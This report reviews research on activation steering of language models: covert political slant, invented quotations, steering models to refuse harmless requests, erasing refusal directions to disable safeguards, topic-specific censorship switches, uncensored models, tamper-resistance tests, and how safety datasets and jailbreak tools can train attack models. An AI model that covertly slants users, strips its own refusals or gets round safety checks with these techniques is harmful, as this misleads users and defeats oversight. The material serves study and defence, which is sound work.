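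Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that weren't about politics. Asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear political difference. An operator could therefore slant some answers to people who never ask about politics, perhaps without intending to.

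The steered model also invented quotations from real people. Even at the weakest steering setting, it quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks as predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30% under Medicare for All. Tam found no source for statements like this. The model usually attributed them to people who plausibly belonged to the side it was arguing for. Such quotations could make propaganda more convincing. They would also make it easier to expose, because a journalist can check whether a politician said something and the operator can't control what the model makes up.

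Two of Tam's five main examples don't fit the claim that steering reliably flips the model's stance. When steered right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare and cited medical charities in support. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, it attacked the plan when steered left and defended its legality when steered right. Tam doesn't say how many of the 150 prompts produced the intended change.

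A slant can also affect how a model judges other people's writing. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered several open models with vectors made using Kim and colleagues' method. The steering changed which statements the models considered politically biased, so a platform that used a steered model as a moderator would apply the model's slant to users' posts. The effect on simulated voting was less consistent, which Zhang attributes to post-training. In an image-generating model, a vector derived from text changed the people and scenery in the pictures.

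### The same operation used to reduce slant

Two studies led by the same researcher used steering to make models more neutral. The first, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, built vectors from pairs of opposing political statements and added them to two models with about 7 billion parameters. On a scale where zero is neutral, these were the scores in Urdu:

| Model | Economic, before | Economic, after | Social, before | Social, after |
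|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.23 | 0.2 |

The two models started on opposite sides of zero, so they had to be steered in opposite directions. Steering moved DeepSeek's social score slightly past zero, giving the model a small slant it didn't have before.

For much of the evaluation, the researchers measured slant by counting keywords. "Free market" and "competition" count as right-leaning, and "inequality" and "exploitation" as left-leaning. By this measure, a reply saying that the free market has failed counts as right-leaning. A model can also look more neutral by avoiding the listed words, even if its arguments don't change.

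The second study, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, aligned the vectors from different languages so that one direction could serve them all. The method also pushes less when the model is uncertain about its next word. The researchers scored the answers from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for left or libertarian views. These are the averages for four of the languages:

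| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 |

Steering removed about two thirds of the slant in each of these languages, whichever side it favored. The averages are based on only 62 statements per language. The 95% confidence intervals before and after steering overlap in English but not in Zulu.

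*Bias Beyond Borders* presents a method for reducing political bias, but running its formulas as printed would increase it. They define the vector as neutral activations minus biased ones, then subtract it from the model's activations, which would push an answer further from neutral. This is presumably a notation error, since the measured slant fell.

Someone has to choose what counts as neutral. On the Political Compass Test, it is the centre of two axes that the test's makers drew. A ruling party could put zero at its own platform and describe the result as reducing bias. *Steering Towards Fairness* warns that over-correction could amount to censorship or erase minority opinions. Removing a political direction entirely doesn't guarantee neutrality. When Tam did this, the model still wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care, a common conservative argument.

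### Reliability

Failures like Tam's two are common with steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the simple method of subtracting averages on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, ethics, politics and other attitudes. Steering worked on average, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the trait.

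Braun and colleagues also found that steering works well only when the activations for the two kinds of text are clearly separate and the differences between them point in much the same direction from one example to the next. Judging by Tam's results, American party politics meets the first condition fairly well when a trained probe is used to find the direction, and less well with plain averages. The reliability test covered only one older model, Llama 2 7B, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

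This unreliability matters more for some aims than for others. Someone who wants to tilt millions of conversations slightly before an election can accept many failures, as long as the average shifts in the intended direction. A censor who wants every answer about a particular massacre to follow the official account would do better with a guard model or fine-tuning.

A steering vector can also shift opinions it wasn't meant to shift. Hu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that describing political opinion on a single axis can mix up separate concepts. Steering a model to the right on taxes may also move it to the right on religion and immigration. This is a particular problem for a government whose ideology doesn't fit the American left and right, such as one that combines nationalism with state ownership of industry.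 Its propagandists would need their own contrasting texts and vector, and none of these experiments tried to build a vector for loyalty to a ruling party.

### Side effects

Steering can make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the trait the vector came from. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code and subtracted the original models' average activations from those of the fine-tuned ones. They added the resulting vectors to the original models and gave these steered models two sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often three of the models gave harmful and coherent answers.

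| Model | First set, before | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 23.3% | 0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 34.0% |

A vector derived from bad programming led the models to help with fraud, malware and other harms. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the source of the vector matters. Cao and colleagues didn't test vectors for political opinions, and their results don't show that slanting a model would make it dangerous in other ways. But they cite an earlier study in which even random vectors weakened models' refusals, so the possibility is worth testing.

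Steering too strongly breaks the model. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers peaked at 37% with a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent. *Steering Towards Fairness* found a milder version of this, with the largest reductions in slant at a strength of 1 and smaller ones beyond it. An operator therefore has to find a limited working range by trial and error for each model, and probably for each language.

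### From slanted answers to changed opinions

All of these political experiments took place in laboratories. The steered language models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading chat services have. Tam notes that larger models may spread political information over several layers or resist this kind of intervention.

The experiments also didn't measure whether the models' output changed what readers believed. The Political Compass Test is particularly far from real use, because it forces the model to choose between four degrees of agreement. Gurgurov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models expressed different politics in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Steering might therefore change a model's test answers a lot and its conversation only a little, or the reverse.

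For a slant to change someone's opinion, the person also has to ask about a subject it affects, find the answer credible and not get a better one elsewhere. A small effect on each person could still add up on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which people talk to steered or unsteered versions of the same model and report their opinions before and after.

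### Steering compared with system prompts and fine-tuning

An operator who wants a slanted chatbot has two better-known options, a hidden system prompt and fine-tuning.

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator needs | A few sentences of instructions | Example answers and a training run | Two sets of contrasting texts and access to the activations |
| What it can specify | Particular subjects and positions | Particular subjects, positions and wording | A general lean in one direction |
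| What could give it away | The model may repeat the prompt, or staff may leak it | Leaked training examples | A leaked vector, which is only a list of numbers |

A system prompt is the easiest way to give a model a political slant. It also works when the operator rents the model from another company and has no access to its weights, which activation steering normally requires. xAI, for example, writes the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, and can change it in minutes.

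Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that prompting changed models' positions on some political issues but not others. No technique they tried changed any model's position on the blockade of Qatar. Steering might succeed where prompts fail, but finding out would require testing both on the same questions.

Fine-tuning gives the operator more control over content than steering does. VC-LLM, the Chinese model trained to defend official positions, learned what to say about specific disputes from tens of thousands of examples. A steering vector contains no such information, so it can make a model's answers more hostile to a political party but can't supply a ministry's version of a border battle.

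Steering takes little computing power compared with most training. Tam's whole analysis took more than 50 hours on a single data-centre chip and about 7 terabytes of storage, after more than 1,000 hours of development, but much of that went into studying the political direction in detail. Someone who only wanted a vector could run a few thousand short texts through the model, as Gurgurov and colleagues did. Once somebody publishes a vector, others can apply it to the same model with almost no extra computing. Because a fixed vector adds the same numbers every time, a developer could build it into the model file as a constant and distribute a slanted model without any training.

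Steering is also the hardest of the three to detect. A user can sometimes trick a chatbot into reciting its system prompt, but when the slant comes from a vector, there is no text to recite. Gurgurov and colleagues warn that people could use their method to promote an ideology "without user awareness". They recommend that any product using it disclose this, but an operator spreading propaganda would ignore that advice.

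Outsiders can still detect the effects. If the chatbot runs on a known open-weight model, researchers can repeatedly ask the chatbot and the original model the same political questions and compare the answers. This would reveal a consistent slant, but not whether steering, a prompt or fine-tuning caused it. It could miss the slant if the operator steered only certain users' conversations, because the researchers' accounts might receive the unsteered model.

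## Refusal directions and the control of what a model declines to say

Steering can also control whether a model answers at all. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 popular open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in the activations. Erasing this refusal direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and barely affected its other abilities. Strengthening it made the model refuse harmless requests.

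*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this account. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. But strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect, apparently because they share a core and differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce.

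The remaining components don't seem to offer much protection. Coalson and Hong (2026) tested four models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* and found that removing one direction still made harmful answers far more common.

### Making a model refuse more

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, treat the refusal direction as a control that an operator can use to make a model refuse more or less. They use "censorship" as a neutral term for any trained restriction on what a model says, since safety training and political censorship both aim to stop a model from producing what its trainer doesn't want.

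They steered eight open models, with between 1.8 and 8 billion parameters, towards refusal. One test used 300 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Another used the safe questions in XSTest, which is designed to catch models that refuse harmless questions because they resemble dangerous ones. Each model answered every question five times, and the guard model WildGuard estimated the probability that each answer was a refusal. The table shows the averages.

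| Model | Ordinary requests, before | Ordinary requests, after | Safe but alarming questions, before | Safe but alarming questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
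| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

After steering, six of the eight models refused nearly everything, while Llama 2 still answered about half of the ordinary requests. A model's initial refusal rate doesn't predict how much steering can raise it. Llama 2 and the two Gemma models all initially refused about a third of the alarming questions, yet only the Gemma models reached a refusal rate of 1.00 on ordinary requests.

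Turning the dial the other way reduced the probability of refusing harmful requests to below 10% for most of the models. Refusals increased gradually between the two extremes. Cyberey and Evans suggest that a company could use this to make a model more cautious with children and more compliant with business customers, much as search engines offer different safety settings. A government could also run one model that refuses more questions from the public than from officials.

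To use refusals for political control, the operator has to limit them to particular subjects. A chatbot that also refuses harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is, is of no use to a censor.

### Refusing only chosen topics

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to trigger refusal only on chosen topics. The method derives a pattern in the model's activations that marks a topic, much as one would derive a steering vector. For each new prompt, the software measures how closely the activations match that pattern. If the match passes a threshold, the software strengthens the refusal direction. Otherwise, it leaves the model alone.

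The researchers first used the switch to make models refuse harmful requests in general. It raised a Qwen 1.5 chat model's refusal rate from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts, but only from 0 to 2.2% on harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with few safeguards, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

The researchers then built separate switches for hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions, health advice and crime planning, using 700 example prompts for each. An operator can combine these, for instance to refuse both hate speech and legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, which would suit an assistant meant to discuss only health. Such a model also refused subjects that weren't used to build the switches, such as gambling and malware. Most of the experiments take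 less than an hour to reproduce, and adding more examples soon stops helping.

None of these topics was political, but the method would probably suit a censor who runs a chat service. It would let the censor ban a new subject within hours of a scandal, without retraining the model or running a second model to check messages. Like other steering methods, it needs no written policy that could leak. The reversed version could confine a chatbot to a list of approved subjects, so the censor wouldn't have to foresee every subject to forbid.

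The switch works less well when subjects are close in meaning. Lee and colleagues found that confining a model to hate speech worked better than confining it to legal opinions, which resemble the other categories more. Praise and criticism of the same president are closer still, so a switch could probably block the president as a subject but might not be able to block criticism while allowing praise. People who download the model can also run it without the switch.

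### Finding political refusals in DeepSeek's models

The same techniques help researchers study censorship that others have built into a model. Cyberey and Evans examined three of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They used 1,455 questions that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to, along with 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The models usually skipped their written reasoning on the political questions, as R1 itself does. The researchers call this "thought suppression".

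| Model size | Political: refused | Political: skipped reasoning | Harmful: refused | Harmful: skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.0% | 59.8% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 7 billion | 32.4% | 75.3% | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| 32 billion | 43.6% | 74.8% | 25.7% | 2.9% |

All three models refused political questions more often than requests for harmful help. The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44% of the political questions without a refusal phrase but skipped its reasoning, and these answers were often close to the Chinese government's position.

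These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found almost no censorship in R1's distilled models. Different questions may explain part of the gap. One of the two collections that Cyberey and Evans used consists of questions that a Qwen model had already refused, and the three distilled models are built on Qwen. Another possible reason is that Cyberey and Evans let the models answer without reasoning first, whereas DeepSeek recommends a setting that prevents this.

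Skipped reasoning is a good sign that a model is refusing, but it doesn't seem to cause the refusal. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of refusals, but also in many short, harmless answers. When the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 ordinary questions, it refused only three.

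Cyberey and Evans then found a direction that tracks thought suppression and steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from it. The steered model could discuss subjects it had been refusing and list reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo in China. This supports the view that many political refusals are shallow and leave the model's knowledge in place.

Steered answers are weaker evidence of what a model "really" thinks. As the researchers increased the steering, the model's answer about Taiwan moved from the One-China principle to acknowledging that the matter is complicated, and then to stating that Taiwan is an independent nation. The answer alone doesn't show whether the strongest setting removed a trained restriction or added its own slant.

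Researchers can sometimes see suppression without steering the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 sensitive topics, chosen because they had the most articles in a dataset of censored texts. For nearly all the topics, the reasoning contained far more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. Full R1's reasoning therefore sometimes covers a forbidden subject that its answer leaves out.

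### Removing political refusals

Several companies have released versions of Chinese models without the political limits. An early one was R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about them.

A fixed list of topics can miss some that a model refuses to discuss, so Rager and colleagues developed a program that searches for such topics and then checks each one with test questions. On Tulu 3, whose developers published its safety training data, the program found 83% of the 36 forbidden topics, slightly more than the 77% the researchers found by asking the model for a list. But on the DeepSeek model, only the program found the politically sensitive topics.

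Researchers found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered political questions freely at full precision. When they compressed the model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory, refusals in line with Communist Party positions came back. Perplexity's training had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without removing it. People who run large models on their own machines often use compressed versions, so a test of the full-precision model could mislead them.

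In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and released a version modified to remove it. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes the results. Interpretic tested both versions in Chinese on the questions written by Pan and Xu, 113 of which are politically sensitive. Another language model classified 98 of the original model's answers to the sensitive questions as censored (86.7%), compared with 4 of the modified version's (3.5%).

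The drop is so large that a few grading errors wouldn't change the overall result, but Interpretic publishes the modified model and so has an interest in a striking comparison. It doesn't name the model that did the grading or say whether people checked any of the labels. It calls its method a "targeted weight edit" but has published no paper or code, so it's unclear whether the edit involved the refusal direction. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no outside replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team. Interpretic itself cautions that a full answer isn't necessarily correct.

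The same article reports a similar result from Hirundo, a company that sells model repairs. Hirundo retrained Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to remove its political behaviour, and the share of answers showing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on a 500-question test that the company wrote.

Neither comparison shows whether the modified models still refuse dangerous requests. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) says that its edited Qwen model no longer refuses political questions but keeps the standard safety limits, and the company published its test questions and code so that others can check. In July 2026, the company reported that its edited version of GLM 5.1, another Chinese model, stayed within one to three points of the original on most ability tests but fell from 42 to 38 on a test of work in a computer terminal. These figures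 also come from the vendor itself.

Editing a model's weights doesn't remove filters that a hosting company has placed around it. SpeechMap, a public project that tests what chatbots will discuss, recorded an unusual number of errors from Alibaba's hosted Qwen-Max in 2025 and took them as a sign of a second layer of censorship on the server. Someone who runs an edited model on their own computer would avoid such a layer.

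### How common uncensored models have become

Most people who remove refusals do it to get a model that complies with any request, not because of Chinese politics. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies. The producers used several techniques, including fine-tuning and editing the refusal direction.

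Before November 2025, people published about 89 new uncensored models a month, not counting compressed copies. Then somebody released software that automates the removal of refusals, so the work no longer required much expertise, and the average rose to about 338 a month. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, mostly from models that other people had altered, so an uncensored model usually survives even if its producer deletes the original.

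About 38% of the altered models came from Chinese developers and 57% from Western ones. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been close to half. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the wide use of Qwen, which suggests people choose it more for its availability than for its political refusals.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by March 2025. This is far more than the number of original models 10a Labs counted over a longer period, probably because the study counted many copies as separate models. The models had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. A few popular models account for much of that total, since even the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable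 for some audiences.

These counts are weak evidence of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75%, many of them general chatbots, could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. An AI classifier sorted the models, so the numbers contain some errors, and an application on GitHub may have no users.

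### What defenders learned

The refusal direction helped explain why different jailbreaks work. Coalson and Hong compared six, ranging from role-play to computer-optimised text, and found that all of them weakened this direction, by as much as 83%. Losing that one internal signal is enough for a chat model to let a harmful request through, whereas a well-designed lock stays shut when one part breaks.

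Refusals may be easy to remove partly because of the training examples. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the fragile refusals of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, to examples that repeatedly opened with the same words. This repetition concentrated what the model learned in a few internal directions. More varied openings spread it out and made the refusals harder to remove. If the result holds for larger models, developers could strengthen refusals with little effort by rewriting their training examples.

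Developers could also, in principle, use a probe on a model's activations to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier research showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful in its activations after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

The finding also led to new training methods. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is suppressed. Coalson and Hong extended this method by finding a refusal direction, blocking it, and training the model to refuse in another way, then repeating these steps with all the earlier directions blocked. The finished model has several independent ways to refuse.

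After this training, the six jailbreaks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average across five models, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. That is a strong result for a company that hosts its own model, but the main tests used trick prompts, and anyone who downloads a model can also alter its weights.

### Training that resists tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals survive when an attacker can change the model. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five that researchers had hardened. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully compliant, specific and convincing. The team counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an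 attacker.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the hardened versions did little better than the rest. TAR, the most effective defence, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, the model hardened with it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original, a drop few customers would accept. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as the 8-billion versions.

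The team also used seven published methods to train its own hardened models, but no method withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack. With carefully chosen settings, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model. Such defences might stop careless or poorly equipped attackers, or prevent a company from accidentally damaging a model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning.

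ReFAT, which was designed to withstand the loss of the refusal direction, was among the five hardened models that failed. Its failure shows that this protection leaves a model open to other kinds of attack. The test doesn't measure how well ReFAT withstands the loss of the refusal direction itself, because eight of the nine attacks retrain the weights and the ninth disturbs the model's activations in a different way.

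Exaggerated claims about defences have made progress harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best methods withstand several hundred steps.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may last longer, because removing a model's refusals can't recover knowledge it never learned. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that recent evidence favours this approach for open-weight models, but called the protections for such models immature overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better tamper resistance as a research goal.

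Researchers are also trying to detect whether a model has been altered. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for signs of tampering in the activations of 14 models. Two of them had been altered with supposedly the same technique, but their activations showed different traces, so a detector built for one alteration may miss another.

Tamper resistance also works the same way whoever uses it. With a method that really worked, a developer could make political refusals in an open-weight model much harder for companies such as Perplexity to remove. Current defences are weak, which is bad for safety but helps people who want to undo censorship.

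### Whether researchers should have published the finding

Cyberey and Evans defend open publication but concede that people can use their method for any purpose. It could help a dissident get politically censored information or help a criminal make a model write phishing messages. They believe that understanding these mechanisms better does more good than harm, and that the knowledge shouldn't belong only to companies and governments, which might use it against the public. The work on DeepSeek's models supports their view, since outsiders used these methods to show that a model contained information that it refused to output.

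Publication also gave developers a reason to test the worst case before releasing weights they can't recall. Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety training is brittle. Without that finding, developers might have kept relying on refusals that looked solid in ordinary tests.

The main argument against publication is that attackers could use the finding immediately, while defenders needed time. Arditi and colleagues describe their way of disabling refusals as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. Better training protects only models released later, and more than a year after the paper, no defence in *TamperBench* reliably protected even those. It is unclear how much attackers needed the finding, since fine-tuning also removes refusals.

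The timing of the growth in uncensored models makes it weaker evidence against the paper. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* dates the start of the rise to April 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published. The sharp jump that 10a Labs recorded came in November 2025, with the release of software that almost anyone could use. The case for restraint is therefore stronger for ready-made removal software than for the research. Such software also adds little to the scientific understanding that Cyberey and Evans want to keep open, though researchers who publish a method still can't control who later turns it into a product.

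## Safety datasets and red-teaming tools as material for attack models

Fine-tuning can remove refusals too, but it needs example answers for the model to imitate. Safety researchers have published large collections of such answers, many of them labelled as harmful, along with jailbreak-writing programs and lists of dangerous requests. Somebody could use this material to train an attack model, which produces harmful output or writes prompts that defeat another model's safeguards.

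### What the datasets contain

Most safety datasets hold one or more of these kinds of entry:

| Kind | What one entry contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A request that a model should refuse, without an answer | Testing how often a model complies |
| Labelled answers | A request, an answer and a label of safe or unsafe | Training and testing guard models |
| Ranked pairs | A request and two answers, with the better one marked | Training a chat model to give better answers |

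*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 requests for harmful behaviour so that researchers can compare attacks and defences on the same test. The list draws on the usage policies of four AI companies and covers subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and misinformation. It leaves out requests that many people make for good reasons, such as writing encryption code. A hundred of the requests come with background text. One of these gives the profile of an invented voter and asks for a personalised email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes.

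*BeaverTails*, from Peking University, contains labelled answers and ranked pairs of answers. More than 70 crowdworkers supplied 333,963 labels for 99,734 question-and-answer pairs, and 55% of the labels were "unsafe". The labels use 14 categories of harm, one of which is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so a guard trained on this data might learn to treat some political discussion as harmful. The workers also made 361,903 comparisons between answers, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

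Every answer in WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, is one that a model should copy, so the dataset doesn't fit neatly into the table. It pairs about 133,000 harmful requests with refusals, and about 129,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. Each group includes both direct requests and requests that use jailbreak tactics.

### Why the data can work in reverse

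A label that marks an answer as unsafe also identifies it as an example of harmful output, as does a ranking that places it below a safe answer. A reward model learns the preferences recorded in the rankings, so if somebody reversed them, a chat model trained on the reward model's scores would learn to prefer harmful answers.

Separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness make the data more useful for training both safer models and attack models. For example, a detailed answer in *BeaverTails* about making methamphetamine is helpful in the narrow sense that it answers the question, but it is also extremely harmful. Separate rankings improved safety training. After training with them, Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, gave more helpful answers than its original version in 86% of comparisons and less harmful ones in 83%, compared with 65% and 69% with a single combined ranking. But separate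 rankings also distinguish competent harmful answers from clumsy ones more clearly than a combined ranking would.

Other datasets contain less that an attacker could reverse. Some list only requests, with no answers for a model to imitate, and WildJailbreak pairs its harmful requests only with refusals. BeaverTails does include harmful answers, but they are short and come from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by current standards. They could teach another model to comply with harmful requests, but probably wouldn't teach it much about chemistry or hacking.

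### Researchers playing the attacker

Several teams have trained harmful models to learn what an attacker could do. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) fine-tuned models on three kinds of bad data, including harmful answers from Safe RLHF, a dataset closely related to BeaverTails. The models behaved harmfully, and the researchers did not release them. Safe RLHF was already public, and the researchers thought their own collection of news biased against Joe Biden would help a malicious user no more than material already online.

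In one documented case, people trained an attack model on harmful answers from Safe RLHF's safety dataset, then used it to help train VC-LLM, a Chinese chatbot that defends official positions.

Researchers who test defences for open-weight models often use BeaverTails as a stand-in for an attacker's data. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a defence called BECON slowed harmful retraining but didn't prevent it. Under the strongest attacks, models protected by two older defences reached a similar level of harm. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), harmful fine-tuning can defeat several newer defences as well. Data collected to make models safer can therefore undo their safety training, at least in the laboratory.

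*Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found that the safer a model was, the more harmful its output tended to be after researchers reversed its alignment, so safety training doesn't necessarily limit the harm an attacker can do with a model.

Developers could use such experiments to decide whether to publish a model's weights, but they seldom report any. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

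### What makers of uncensored models use

Outside research labs, people who retrain models to remove refusals use harmful data, but it's hard to tell how much of it began as safety data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 398 datasets with harmful content and another 161 from which somebody had removed refusals and ethical remarks. It found 1,620 uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning, but datasets were listed for only 637 of them. It classed 454 of those 637 as trained on harmful content and the other 183 as trained on data without refusals.

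Language models generated 55 of the 398 harmful datasets, 28 came from websites such as Reddit and role-play forums, and 28 were combinations or parts of other harmful datasets. This leaves the origins of most of the datasets unexplained. One case looks like repurposing, because one of the study's main examples of an uncensored model has the same name as a dataset the study describes as a benchmark for evaluating alignment.

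At least 36 of the datasets with refusals removed were made from ordinary collections of conversations by deleting the parts where a model declined or moralised. Their makers didn't need a record of harmful answers.

People can also remove refusals without training on any answers, by editing a model's refusal direction. The study tested a sample of models on 55 harmful prompts. Models uncensored by training or fine-tuning complied with 78% of the prompts, compared with 21% for the models they were built from. Models with an edited refusal direction complied with 68%, compared with 13% before the edit. The samples were small, with about a dozen uncensored models for each method, but both methods clearly increased compliance.

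10a Labs counted 178 harmful datasets among 12,360 items on Hugging Face related to removing safeguards. An AI model labeled the items in a single pass, and nobody checked the labels by hand. 10a Labs also found that people who made hacking tools and malware generators on GitHub generally took an existing uncensored model and added instructions and software around it. Building a tool this way doesn't require a dataset, although whoever made the uncensored model may have used one.

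The best evidence on criminals' use of uncensored models comes from three underground forums. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* collected 16,106 listings from them and found 32 that concerned such models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a cheap substitute for a commercial criminal chatbot. The researchers searched for the names of models they had already identified, so they would have missed sellers who hide which model they use.

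The study also identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models. Erotic role-play was the most common offering, available on 37 of them, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Tracing these services to a particular safety dataset would require training records that most model makers don't publish.

### Automated red-teaming and auditing tools

Automated red-teaming tools write trick prompts, send them to a target model and use a classifier to judge the replies. They usually report an attack success rate:

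attack success rate = prompts that drew out the harmful behaviour ÷ all prompts tried

If 30 of 200 prompts work, the success rate is 15%. The developer can then study those 30 prompts and train the model to refuse them.

Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method, but no method worked on all the models. They then trained a model against the most effective method, updating the attack prompts as the model learned to resist them. This kind of attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B. The model improved less against attacks unlike those used in training, and it scored slightly lower in general conversation than a similar model (6.0 compared with 6.5).

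*WildTeaming at Scale* describes a tool that combines jailbreak tactics found in real users' chat logs. The researchers collected about 105,000 instances of these tactics and grouped them into some 5,700 types. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, the tool eventually succeeded on 80% of 159 harmful requests, about the same as the 79% achieved by an earlier tool called PAIR. The new tool was better at finding several different attacks on the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks within 30 tries, its success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR.

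Finding several attacks helps a developer more than an attacker, because the developer has to block all of them and the attacker needs only one that works. An attacker would still benefit from having others once the developer fixes the first.

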